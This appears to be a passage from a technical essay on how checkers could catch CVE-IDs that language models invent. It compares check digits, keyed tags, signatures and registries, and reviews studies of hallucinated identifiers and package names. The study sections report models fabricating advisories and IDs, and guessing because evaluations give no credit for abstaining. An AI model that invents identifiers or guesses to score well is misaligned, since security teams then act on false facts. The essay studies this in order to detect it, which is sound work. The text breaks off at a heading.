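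The recording had supplied the first four digits, but the last digit had to satisfy Luhn's rule. Goldberg was out walking the dogs and couldn't remember the details, so the attempt ended there. The fraudsters were using the card industry's check digit to keep out people who made up numbers, and it worked against someone without pencil and paper.

The Luhn check does not prevent people from inventing payment card numbers that pass it. Goldberg's article includes the specimen 4217 6601 2345 6784, whose last digit follows from the other fifteen by Luhn's rule. A short program can compute the last digit for any other fifteen. Goldberg therefore gives the check at best a minor role in security, weeding out people who try numbers at random.

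A check digit stops a careless model more often than a fraudster, because a fraudster will learn the rule to get a number past the check, while a model doesn't ordinarily generate numbers for that purpose. But this protection lasts only as long as the model doesn't apply the rule, and designers of checkers can't count on that for the model's next version.

### Keyed tags

A rule can stop someone who knows it only if it includes something they don't have. A keyed tag is a short code that the issuer calculates from the identifier and a secret key. If the CVE Program had added a six-digit tag to each CVE-ID, the flaw in the invented mail server Larkspur might have been CVE-1900-20417-508316. The issuer would run the identifier and the key through a message authentication code, a standard cryptographic function whose results look random to anyone without the key, and reduce the result to six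 digits.

Someone who knows which function the issuer uses but doesn't have the key still has to guess the tag, and a guess at a tag of t digits succeeds with probability 10^−t. With six digits, each identifier a model invents has a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If the model can submit n guesses and learn which ones fail, its chance of getting one right rises to about n × 10^−t, so the issuer has to limit the number of attempts.

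Payment cards already work like this. The issuing bank calculates the three-digit security code on the back from the card number, the expiry date and a secret key. Someone who invents a card number that passes Luhn's rule and happens to match a real account still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing the code on the first try.

A keyed tag also catches typing errors, but without the guarantees of a good check digit. A one-digit keyed tag would miss about a tenth of single-digit errors, all of which Damm's table catches. The difference hardly matters with a six-digit tag, which would miss only about one in a million.

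The main drawback of keyed tags is that the key needed to check a tag can also make one. If the CVE Program published the key inside a free checking tool, any model that could run code could produce valid tags, and a tag would be no better than a long check digit. If the Program kept the key and ran a checking service, each check would require a network request, which could just fetch the CVE record itself. The more than 530 CNAs would also need either the key or a central office to issue their tags, and one leak of the key would make every tag worthless. Keyed tags therefore suit a bank or theatre that checks its own cards or tickets much better than a public naming system that strangers use.

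### Digital signatures

A digital signature removes the need to share a secret with the checker. The issuer signs with a private key and can freely share the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not make them. A program with a copy of the public key could verify a signed CVE-ID offline, and a model without the private key would have practically no chance of inventing a signed ID that passed.

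The signature, like a keyed tag, can cover more than the number. If a CNA signed the CVE-ID together with the product name, a checker could reject a report that attached a genuine Larkspur ID to a photo gallery. Both sides would have to write the product name identically, since a signature fails if a single character differs.

Signatures are too long to read out over the phone or put in a headline. Ed25519, a widely used scheme, produces 64 bytes, which take about 86 characters to write as text. A signature could go in a machine-readable field beside the short name, but most reports would quote only the short name, leaving the checker nothing to verify. Somebody would also have to distribute every CNA's public key and revoke it if the matching private key were stolen.

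Even a valid signature proves only that a CNA issued the identifier at some point. The signature still verifies if the CNA later rejects the identifier, so detecting the rejection requires a current copy of the registry, or at least a current list of withdrawn identifiers.

### Identifiers derived from content

Some identifiers can be checked against the thing they name. A cryptographic hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length. If that string is the document's name, anyone with the document can recalculate the name and compare. Git, which most programmers use to keep the history of their code, names each saved version this way, normally with 40 hexadecimal digits.

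A check digit is also a short result calculated from a longer input, but Goldberg explains why it can't do the same job. With only ten possible check digits, finding another number with the same digit takes no effort. A cryptographic hash has to make three things infeasible:

- working back from a result to an input that produces it;
- finding a second input with the same result as a given one;
- finding any two inputs that share a result.

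The second property ties a name to one document. If the hash function is sound, nobody can swap in a different advisory under the same name.

Deriving each CVE-ID from a hash of its record would suit the way people use CVE-IDs badly, although it would let readers confirm that an ID belongs to the attached record without trusting a central list. A CNA often reserves an ID weeks before the description is final, when there is no settled text to hash. Later corrections to the record would change the ID. Two people who independently described the same flaw would also get two different IDs, and the CVE list was set up to end that confusion.

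A hash doesn't prevent invention either. A model that can run code can write an advisory for a flaw that doesn't exist and calculate a correct hash for it. The match shows that the hash and the document belong together, but not that any CNA ever saw them. If a report gives the hash without the document, a checker can't tell it from 40 random characters unless the document can be found in some store.

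### Long random identifiers

In the last design, the issuer picks each identifier at random from a space so large that nearly all of it stays unused. Looking up an identifier then exposes almost any invented one, but the design does not support offline checking.

GitHub uses such names for its security advisories. GHSA-jfh8-c2jp-5v3q, for example, refers to the Log4j flaw that is also CVE-2021-44228. The prefix is followed by twelve characters, each from a set of 20 letters and digits that leaves out vowels and easily confused symbols. This allows 20¹² names, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. If GitHub had assigned a million of them, a random well-formed guess would match an assigned name about once in four billion attempts. CVE-IDs are assigned from much more crowded ranges of numbers, so a successful lookup is much weaker evidence that the ID wasn't a guess.

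The restricted alphabet is itself a crude check. Twelve characters picked at random from all 26 letters and ten digits would all fall within the permitted set less than once in a thousand attempts. Like a check digit, this stops only those who don't know the rule, and a model trained on enough GitHub advisories will probably have learned it.

PubMed, the index of medical literature, numbers its entries consecutively, so a small invented number can match a real paper. Wikipedia's guide describes a machine-written article on computer aids for people with brain injuries in which the third source was given PubMed number 3, which belongs to a 1975 paper on the chemistry of an enzyme. The user kept the link because it worked. Between 2018 and 2023, a design flaw in Wikipedia's editing software also led many editors to insert low PubMed numbers by accident, without using AI. As a result, a list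 of Disney television films cited a paper on rat livers.

European medicine packs carry random serial numbers for the same reason. Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/161 requires each pack it covers to have a unique identifier that includes a product code and a serial number of up to 20 characters. An algorithm must randomise the serial number so that the probability of guessing it is negligible, and in any case below one in ten thousand. According to Recital 7 of the official text on EUR-Lex, the purpose is to keep falsifiers from guessing serial numbers.

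To keep the chance of a correct guess below the legal limit, most possible serial numbers must go unused. A manufacturer with ten million packs of a product on the market needs at least 100 billion equally likely serial numbers for it, which eleven random digits provide. Twenty random letters and digits would allow about 10³¹, making the chance of a correct guess far lower than the limit.

Healthcare Packaging, a trade publication, explains how consecutive serial numbers would help counterfeiters in the United States. A counterfeiter could buy a few real packs, note their numbers and print neighbouring ones on the fakes. If a wholesaler then checked those numbers with the manufacturer's verification service, the service would confirm each one because it belongs to a genuine pack. Even a lookup that worked correctly would therefore fail to detect the fakes.

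Random serial numbers still need a registry. The European Commission's regulation requires both the numbers and a repository system, and a pharmacist has to scan a serial number and check it against that system to find out whether it is genuine. Manufacturers have to upload their serial numbers, and somebody has to pay for the database and keep it running.

| Design | How an invented identifier can pass | Main cost | Is a registry still needed? |
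|---|---|---|---|
| Public check digit | One chance in ten if its author ignores the rule; always if its author applies it | One more digit | Yes, to show assignment |
| Keyed tag of t digits | One chance in 10^t per guess | Someone must guard the key and run the checks | Not to show issue; yes for the record and any later rejection |
| Digital signature | Practically never without the private key | Dozens of extra characters; managing the keys | Not to show issue; yes for the record and any later rejection |
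| Hash of the content | If its author invents the document too | Every revision changes the name | Not to match a document in hand; yes to show issue |
| Long random identifier | Always passes offline; almost never passes a lookup | Hard to remember or type | Yes, for every check |

None of the designs in the table can detect a copied identifier unless the check also covers what the identifier is attached to. A counterfeiter can photograph the code on a genuine pack and print it on a thousand fakes. The European system limits the damage by having pharmacists mark each serial number as used when they hand over the medicine, so a second pack with the same number raises an alarm. This doesn't work for CVE-IDs, because thousands of reports may cite the same one correctly. A model that has memorized a genuine CVE-ID can repeatedly attach it to the wrong flaw.

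## What the CVE-ID format can reveal, and the check digit it was never given

A CVE-ID carries no check digit, tag or signature. Without the registry, a program can judge it only by its written form. The CVE Program's *CVE JSON 5.0 schema*, which fixes the machine-readable layout of CVE records, gives that form as a pattern:

`^CVE-[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{4,19}$`

A format-valid CVE-ID consists of the capital letters CVE, a hyphen, four digits for the year, a second hyphen and a sequence number of 4 to 19 digits, with nothing before or after. The CVE Program's archived guide, *CVE ID Syntax Change*, adds that only the sequence numbers 1 to 999 have leading zeros, which bring them up to four digits, as in CVE-2014-0001. No digit is calculated from the others, so replacing one digit of the sequence number almost always gives another format-valid CVE-ID.

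### What a program can reject without a lookup

The schema's pattern does not enforce the rule about zeros. It accepts CVE-2021-044228, which no CNA should ever assign. MITRE's *Technical Guidance for Handling the New CVE ID Syntax* (2014) suggests a stricter pattern:

`^CVE-\d{4}-(0\d{3}|[1-9]\d{3,})$`

Here `\d` stands for any digit and the bar means "or". The sequence number is either a 0 followed by three digits, or a non-zero digit followed by at least three more. This pattern sets no maximum length, so a careful checker applies both. The NVD is more lenient and accepts lowercase "cve". It answers a malformed query with an error message that includes the NVD's own pattern.

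None of these patterns restricts the year. Docs.rs' *Crate cve_id*, the manual for a small program that reads CVE-IDs, notes that even CVE-0000-0000 is syntactically valid. In GitHub's *Document CVD ID format in CVE_Record_Format.json*, a contributor to the CVE record format objected to this, gave CVE-1010-1010101010 as an example, and suggested a pattern that would limit the year to this century or the last.

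A checker can catch more errors by using what is known about how CNAs assign numbers. The programme began in 1999, so an earlier year is wrong. Under the CVE Program's current rules, a CNA should take the year from one of three dates: the flaw's first public disclosure, the record's first publication, or the reservation of the number. A year well in the future fits none of them. Next year is harder to rule out in late December, when a CNA may be reserving numbers for flaws it will disclose in January. An ID with last year's date is normal in a report about a new flaw.

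| String | Schema pattern | MITRE's strict pattern | Other reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 | Passes | Passes | None |
| CVE-2021-442 | Fails | Fails | Not needed |
| CVE-2021-044228 | Passes | Fails | Not needed |
| CVE-2021-0000 | Passes | Passes | Each year's numbers start at 1 |
| CVE-1010-1010101010 | Passes | Passes | No CVE-IDs before 1999 |
| CVE-1900-20417 | Passes | Passes | The prefix is for examples and tests |
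| CVE-2062-44228 | Passes | Passes | The year is still to come |

Some strings that fail the strict pattern are easy to repair. "CVE: 2014-1234" almost certainly means CVE-2014-1234, and MITRE's guidance describes how a program might convert one into the other. Conversion can also produce the wrong ID, though. MITRE found one program that turned a request for CVE-2014-456132 into CVE-4561-0032. MITRE recommends running the strict pattern again after any conversion, but that would not have caught this error, because CVE-4561-0032 passes and only its year shows that it is wrong.

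These tests catch few invented numbers. Of the 100,000 strings of five digits, the ban on leading zeros excludes 10,000, so by Verhoeff's measure the redundancy is 10%, compared with 90% for a check digit. The 10% applies only to digits picked at random. A model trained on thousands of CVE-IDs is unlikely to start a five-digit number with a zero or to write the year 2062.

### Numbers above the range in use

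Suppose a model writes CVE-2026-900000 in a report dated November 2026. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. The ID's sequence number, 900000, is about nine times either count. The ID is probably wrong, but a program can't reject it for that reason alone.

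Sequence numbers run higher than the number of published records, partly because CNAs reserve IDs before publishing records. Rijo cited CVE-2026-109618 in October, when Craci's count for the year was about 82,000.

Some genuine CVE-IDs have much higher numbers. In May 2016 a CNA called Distributed Weakness Filing began assigning CVE-IDs with seven-digit numbers, which start at a million. Even nine years later, a running count would not have come near that, since CVE.ICU counted 48,150 CVEs for all of 2025, less than a twentieth of a million.

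MITRE has also skipped ahead in its numbering on purpose. *Assignment of CVE IDs with 5 or more digits* (Christey Coley, 2015), a post to an open-source security mailing list, gives CVE-2014-9509 as the last number MITRE had allocated for 2014 as of 4 January 2015. Nine days later MITRE published 92 longer IDs to test whether other people's software could read them. They included CVE-2014-100001, whose number was more than ten times the highest in the ordinary sequence. The CVE Program's *Status Update on CVE ID Syntax Change* (2015) explains that 70 of the 92 were normal entries, and that MITRE used real flaws from 2014 that had not yet received a number. MITRE decided partly at random which flaws got five digits and which got six. A checker that rejected everything above the usual range would have rejected correct citations of real vulnerabilities.

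A very high number is therefore a reason to look the ID up, perhaps before other IDs. A program could set a cut-off only if it had recent registry data showing how high this year's numbers had gone.

People who need harmless example IDs have also turned to high numbers. In a message on the board's list, the CVE Program (2017) recorded an idea to reserve the numbers 900000 to 999999 of each year for testing. The present rules instead use the prefix CVE-1900-, which a program can recognise without checking the sequence number. Older examples are harder to recognise. A post on jericho.blog lists eight sample IDs from 2014, including CVE-2014-54321 and CVE-2014-999999, that MITRE put in the registry as rejected. The post also describes a new GitHub project whose documentation used CVE-2023-12345, a correctly formatted ID that a person had made up. Nobody had assigned that ID at the time, but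 a CNA still could, and people who monitor such sources had to work out whether it referred to a real flaw.

### Truncated numbers

Until 2014 every sequence number had exactly four digits, and a lot of software relied on that. If such software keeps only the first four digits of the sequence number in CVE-2014-12345, it produces CVE-2014-1234, which belongs to a different flaw. MITRE had seen this happen in real products. No test on the shortened string can reveal the error, because the string is itself a valid CVE-ID.

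To guard against truncated IDs, MITRE issued none of the IDs from CVE-2014-1000 to CVE-2014-1199. Any number from 10000 to 11999 that loses its last digit falls in this range, so a search for the shortened ID finds nothing, and MITRE's website displayed a warning about truncation. Like a check digit, this gap makes a common error produce an invalid number, but the user still has to search the registry to discover that the number is unused.

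MITRE's September 2014 reminder, *CVE ID Syntax Change*, reported trouble with the new format in at least six products or services. Two months after the test IDs came out, MITRE had heard of no significant errors. Jericho, however, writes that the change was still causing problems half a decade later, and that many CNAs didn't know their own systems were affected until he told them.

Truncation can also cause a checker to flag a CVE-ID that a language model wrote correctly. If the checker searches a report with an old pattern that matches only four digits after the year, it will extract CVE-2021-4422 from CVE-2021-44228, then fetch the wrong record and report a mismatch.

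### The redesign of 2012 and 2013

The format could have included a check digit. By late 2012 the programme was close to running out of four-digit numbers, since MITRE thought it might assign more than 10,000 IDs in 2013. After a teleconference of the editorial board on 31 October, it circulated eight possible formats in MITRE's *CVE ID Syntax Change and Options*:

| Option | Format | Example | IDs available, by MITRE's estimate |
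|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year and as many digits as needed | CVE-2013-12345 | 1,000,000 a year with six digits |
| 2 | Year and five digits | CVE-2013-01234 | 100,000 a year |
| 3 | Year and six digits | CVE-2013-012345 | 1,000,000 a year |
| 4 | A made-up year once the real one is full | CVE-3013-1234 | 100,000,000 in all |
| 5 | Year and four hexadecimal digits | CVE-2013-A9E4 | 65,535 a year |
| 6 | Year and four letters or digits | CVE-2013-ZW1K | 1.7 million a year |
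| 7 | Year, as many digits as needed, check digit | CVE-2013-12345-6 | Effectively unlimited |
| 8 | Eight digits without a year | CVE#12345678 | 100,000,000 in all |

Option 4 would have made checking harder, because an impossible year is one of the few errors a checker can detect from the string alone.

Three options remained in MITRE's *CVE ID Syntax Change* (2013), a call for public comment dated 22 January. Option A was the fixed six digits of option 3, Option B was the variable length of option 1, and Option C was the check digit of option 7, to be calculated by Luhn's rule. MITRE's Common Configuration Enumeration, a list of names for computer settings, already used similar identifiers.

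MITRE gave two main reasons for a check digit. The first was typing errors, which occurred in CVE-IDs several times a year, sometimes in vendors' own advisories. People then had to spend time sorting out the confusion, although MITRE admitted that it didn't know how often this happened. The second was that the final hyphen and digit would clearly mark where the number ended. Under Option C, a program could read CVE-2014-1234-3 and CVE-2014-1234567-4 by the same rule, and could detect a truncated ID because the check digit would be missing.

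However, MITRE expected many existing programs to fail on the first ID in the new format. People used to the old format might leave off the check digit, and the longer IDs would be harder to use in conversation. In *CVE ID Syntax Change*, Weimer (2013) asked for the check digit to be added without its own hyphen. This would have spared programmers an extra change, but it would also have removed the mark showing where the number ended.

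### The ballots

One voter in the CVE Program's *CVE ID Syntax Change* thread ranked Option C first, but recommended replacing its Luhn check digit with one calculated by Verhoeff's or Damm's method, since both detect more transpositions. The voter thought Luhn's only advantage was that people could calculate it by hand, and doubted that anybody would. For users who forgot the check digit, the voter suggested letting search tools accept an ID without it. The digit would mainly serve publishers of advisories, who could check that they had cited the right ID.

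MITRE's own ballot, *CVE ID Syntax Change*, ranked B first, then A, then C, and described this as the CVE team's consensus but not a unanimous view. Some team members believed that people would use the check digit unevenly, that the longer format would itself cause more copying errors, and that it would confuse many users. Some also thought the check digit need not be part of the official ID, since the programme could add it later as supplementary information.

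The ballot also contains a curious argument for Option B, that a mistyped ID would be more likely to still be a valid CVE-ID, or at least a recognisable one. This may help a person who can see from the context what the writer meant, but it is a disadvantage for software, which can't detect an error that produces a valid ID.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, ranked Option B first, C second and A last. In *CVE ID Syntax Change*, Manion (2013), who cast CERT/CC's vote, considered a check digit unnecessary because people mostly use CVE-IDs to search for things, and there was "no strong reason" to distinguish an ID that fails its check from one that finds no match. Like MITRE, Manion thought a check could be added later within Option B's format.

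This argument works as long as the wrong ID finds nothing. But if someone mistypes an ID and enters one that belongs to another flaw, the search succeeds and the user gets no warning. A check digit would usually have caught the mistake. For example, under Option C the two PHP flaws from October 2026 would have been CVE-2026-109618-2 and CVE-2026-109619-0. Someone who mistook one for the other by miscopying the last digit of the sequence number would have produced an ID that fails its check, instead of a valid ID for the other flaw.

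The first vote closed in April 2013. MITRE's *CVE ID Syntax Vote* (2013) reported seven votes for Option A, seven for Option B and four for Option C. An option needed ten of the 18 votes to win. The four supporters of Option C split evenly between A and B as their second choice, so their preferences could not break the tie. The informal public consultation had also ended with A and B tied and C behind.

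For the second round, from 8 to 22 May, the CVE Program (2013) dropped Option C and lengthened Option A to eight digits, because some members had worried that six would run out. In *CVE ID Syntax change*, Boyle (2013) announced that 15 of the 23 eligible voters had chosen B and three had chosen A. Some members complained that eight digits were too many and that a shorter Option A might have done better, but the board did not reopen the vote. According to a copy of the final announcement at CXSecurity (2013), MITRE treated Option B as chosen from 6 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2014.

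### What the digit would have caught

MITRE didn't specify in its call for comment which digits the check covers, but the examples show that it covers the year and the sequence number together. For CVE-2014-1234, Luhn's rule gives 4 if applied to the sequence number alone and 3 if applied to 20141234, and the published example is CVE-2014-1234-3. All nine examples fit this reading, as does CVE-2013-12345-6 from the earlier list.

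For the Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-44228, the calculation is:

| Digit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Contribution | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The contributions add up to 34, so the check digit is 6 and the full ID would have been CVE-2021-44228-6. A correct copy has a total of 40. Some copying errors change the last digit of that total and some don't:

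| Written as | Error | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44282-6 | Last two digits of the sequence number swapped | 43 | Caught |
| CVE-2020-44228-6 | Wrong year | 39 | Caught |
| CVE-2021-77228-6 | 44 changed to 77 | 40 | Missed |
| CVE-2021-44822-6 | 228 reversed to 822 | 40 | Missed |

The check should cover the year, because the same sequence number can exist in several years. Luhn's rule is known to miss the change from 44 to 77. Verhoeff's pentagon method would have caught it in this position, because after the substitutions the two 4s combine as 1 ∗ 5 = 6 and the two 7s as 8 ∗ 9 = 4. The voter who asked for a better rule had a point, but the gain would be small if people miscopy CVE-IDs as Verhoeff's clerks miscopied six-digit account numbers, since Luhn's rule would then catch about 98% of the errors.

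Under any of these rules, Option C would have exposed about nine in ten IDs from a model that made up the check digit instead of calculating it. The current format exposes almost none of them. Option C would therefore have been more useful against IDs made up by language models than against vendors' occasional typing errors, which were the problem the board was considering in 2013.

Getting that benefit would have required people to write the digit every time. IDs from before 2014 would have had none, and if writers often left it off newer ones, as MITRE expected, a checker could not have treated a missing digit as an error. A model could then have written the short form, which would have been common enough in its training text, and the ID would have gone untested. A checker can't solve this now by calculating the digit itself, because the calculation gives a digit for any CVE-ID, real or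 invented, and can reveal a mistake only if the report already contains a digit to compare with the result.

Even if everyone had included Option C's check digit, it would not have caught a genuine ID attached to the wrong flaw. It also would have caught nothing written by a generator that computed the digit.

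## Why language models invent CVE-IDs, and whether the model itself can tell

A checker without access to the registry can find few errors from the written form of a CVE-ID, but it can also examine the model that wrote the ID. A model calculates a probability for every digit it produces. If those probabilities differ between recalled and made-up IDs, software could use the difference as a warning. How well that works depends on why models make up IDs.

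### A number that nothing predicts

Knowing about a flaw makes it possible to guess part of its CVE-ID. The year usually matches the year of disclosure, and a flaw from December tends to have a higher number than one from January. Knowing the product helps a little if its maker reserves numbers in batches, but the type of bug and its severity don't help. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 CVEs for 2025, so even a model that picked the correct tenth of that range would still have about 4,800 numbers to choose from.

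*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of fact arbitrary. Its main example is a person's birthday. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. Learning a million other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out this person's. In the same way, a model that has learned the CVE-ID of every published flaw in a mail server still can't work out the ID of the next one.

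### Why rare facts produce errors

A language model first learns to imitate a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors about arbitrary facts even if the text contains no mistakes. The number of errors depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples that concern a fact mentioned only once.

If one in five of the security advisories someone has read concerns a flaw that came up only once, then about one in five of the next advisories will concern a flaw that reader has never met. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. When a flaw never came up in training, a language model has no information about its ID, so any number it writes will almost certainly be wrong. It will usually write one anyway, because people who write about a published flaw normally give its ID, and the model imitates them. The flaws that appeared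 once in training are used to estimate how many others the model has missed. They aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it could have memorised their IDs.

With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single cut-off. This is a weaker test than full calibration, which requires, for example, that answers to which the model assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

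In a hypothetical training set of a million passages, each pairing a flaw with its CVE-ID, 200,000 passages concern flaws that appear nowhere else, so the singleton rate is 20%. Each flaw has tens of thousands of possible wrong numbers, so 2/E is negligible. The third term is 11.8 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least about 8% of the IDs wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method produces a calibrated model with an error rate below about 21% in this case. The two limits get closer as the training set grows.

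These percentages apply when people ask about each flaw as often as it came up in the training text, where famous flaws dominate. Someone who asks only about little-known plug-ins will see many more errors.

The proof assumes that every answer has one written form, that all possible answers were equally likely beforehand, and that the training text is correct. CVE-IDs do have one written form, but some numbers are more likely than others for a given flaw. This probably matters little, because *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a similar bound. According to *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, that earlier work also covered cases where some unseen statements are more likely to be true than the average one, up to a fixed factor. Mistakes in the training text should raise the error rate. Questions about flaws newer than the text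 should also raise it, because the proof assumes that people ask about the same range of facts as the training examples cover.

It is less clear that many CVE-IDs are singletons, because each published record appears in both the CVE list and the NVD, and often in a vendor's advisory. Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. If a model's training text included full copies of both databases, the theorem would explain few of its mistakes about older flaws. The better explanation would then be that the model doesn't retain everything it has read, which Kalai and colleagues treat as a separate cause of error. Counting singletons also isn't enough to calculate an error rate. In the experiments for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the strength of the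 relationship between singletons and errors varied widely with the type and size of the model and with the data.

### Why models don't just say they don't know

The theorem applies to models that have just finished pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never invents anything, by having it answer from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, so they could in principle teach a model to leave the CVE-ID out.

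Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores 0.01 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

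A request that presupposes an answer can add to the pressure to give one. Ding and colleagues cite work by Ullah and others in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code. A report template with a box labelled "CVE-ID" probably has a similar effect, because an empty box makes the report look unfinished.

### ChatGPT and 200 CVE-IDs in 2024

Abdullah and colleagues tested ChatGPT between April and June 2024, so their results are now history. Besides their 100 made-up IDs, they drew 100 real ones at random from GitHub's advisory database. They then ran six tests:

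| What ChatGPT received | What it had to produce | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real CVE-IDs | An advisory for each | 96 looked credible |
| 100 IDs absent from the NVD | An advisory for each | 97 looked credible |
| The same 100 absent IDs | A verdict, real or fake | None flagged as fake |
| 100 real advisories | The CVE-ID | 94 correct |
| Its own advisories for the real IDs | The CVE-ID | 1 matched the ID it had started from |
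| Its own advisories for the absent IDs | A CVE-ID | 10 were in the database |

"Credible" meant only that someone might believe the advisory. The study's single evaluator marked an advisory down for inconsistencies, such as a publication year that didn't match the ID. Of ChatGPT's 100 advisories for real IDs, the evaluator found 95 totally different from the originals, three quite different and two somewhat different. ChatGPT's invented advisories were as convincing for real IDs as for made-up ones. A second evaluator might have categorized a few advisories differently, but would hardly have changed the overall result.

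The prompt encouraged this by listing the fields to fill in, including the affected version and the severity, and telling ChatGPT to return only those fields. A model that followed the instructions had nowhere to write that it didn't recognise the ID. The real-or-fake test did allow such an answer. ChatGPT's score on the fake IDs was the same as that of a program that calls every ID real, and the published results don't include how it judged the 100 real IDs.

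The 94 correct IDs are surprising given the 95 unrecognisable advisories. A description contains many clues, such as a product name and version, whereas a number contains almost none, so a model may find it easier to produce the number from the description than the description from the number. ChatGPT may also have simply copied the IDs, because the sample advisory in the paper has its CVE-ID on the first line, and Abdullah and colleagues don't mention removing that line before the test. However, the six mistakes would then be hard to explain.

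In the last test, ChatGPT described vulnerabilities it had made up and then gave them CVE-IDs. Ten of those IDs belonged to real records, so an existence check would have passed them. How often an invented ID matches a real record depends on how many of a year's plausible numbers CNAs have assigned.

### Newer models on similar tasks

Models have since improved at tasks of this kind. Programmers download ready-made packages of code by name from public registries, and models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen and others found rates of invented names between 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeats that study with 199,845 prompts and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Overall rates had fallen significantly, but every developer's models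 still invented names that attackers could register and use to distribute malicious code.

Version numbers are closer to CVE-IDs, because in both a string of digits is right only if a registry lists it. According to Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended nonexistent package versions about a quarter of the time, and the rate has since fallen almost fourfold. Sonatype sells software for managing packages, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Version numbers are also easier to guess than CVE-IDs because they usually go up in small steps.

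Some models now decline to guess. Monperrus (2026), a software researcher, asked 29 models about Monperrus's own life, and several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. But the test covered only one person with a public career, so it is weak evidence of how models would handle a minor flaw in a little-used plug-in.

Models still made many errors on harder questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions. Claude Opus 4.5 made things up in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so in 38.2% with search. These figures don't estimate the error rate for CVE-IDs today, because the models are no longer the newest and the test was meant to be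 difficult. Still, letting Claude Opus 4.5 read sources instead of relying on memory roughly halved its error rate, which is a large gain.

None of these tests counted CVE-IDs. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models, lists "invented CVE patches" among the faults of ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 when they give advice on hardware security. This suggests that the problem continued after 2024, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

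### When the model only has to copy

Copying an identifier from a document is much easier for language models than recalling it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) tested how well five models could find IP addresses in deliberately disguised code. Two of the models never reported an address that wasn't there. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models reported one in fewer than 0.25% of queries, and Google's Gemini in 4.8%, which is still far below the error rates for recall.

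In *Beyond the Syntax*, a July 2026 study of intrusion detection, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues gave openly available models a description of a network and the CVEs that affected its devices. The models had to write rules for Snort, a program that scans network traffic for signs of attack. In some runs they also received proofs of concept, code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw.

Di Filippo and colleagues counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that wasn't in the input, apart from standard placeholders. They also counted it if its description referred to a CVE or proof of concept that was neither in the input nor logically linked to a CVE that was. By this definition, the share of hallucinated rules was 2.81% without proofs of concept and 12.91% with them.

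Most of those errors were unrelated IP addresses, so the share of rules with a wrong CVE-ID was much smaller than either figure. That share may include real IDs as well as unassigned ones, because Di Filippo and colleagues count any ID from outside the input as hallucinated and describe no comparison with the registry. They suspect that the models reused addresses from published Snort rules they had memorised, or copied sample addresses from the proofs of concept. The extra code also lengthened the average input from about 7,500 tokens to more than 58,000, which gave the models more material to confuse.

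Their definition can also be used as a check that needs no registry. When a model summarises documents, a program can list the CVE-IDs in the documents and flag any other ID in the summary. This catches made-up IDs, and miscopied ones unless the altered ID also appears in the documents. The program can't detect when the model has swapped the IDs of two flaws, and it wrongly flags a relevant ID that the model correctly supplied from its training data.

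A model may also fail to notice that it has the wrong document. *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) tested models with questions about 500 CVEs, each supplied with the record of a different CVE. The models often treated the supplied record as correct and based their answers on it. Every ID in such an answer could come from the input and still be attached to the wrong flaw.

### What signals from the model can measure

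When a model has no document to copy from, a checker can try to find out whether it is guessing. That is a different question from whether the ID is right:

| Where the ID came from | Does the model appear to be guessing? | Is the ID right? |
|---|---|---|
| A correct pair memorised in training | No | Yes |
| A wrong pair memorised in training | No | No |
| A pair that was correct until the CNA rejected the ID | No | No longer |
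| Plausible digits to fill a gap | Usually | Almost never |

Models have many chances to memorise wrong pairs of CVE-ID and flaw. Vendors mistype IDs in their own advisories, old software cuts off the last digit, and automated news feeds publish invented IDs that later models may train on. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training text. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), a paper on changing CVE information, adds that updates appear piecemeal across the NVD, project documentation and code repositories, so a model can learn contradictory accounts of one flaw.

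### Token probability

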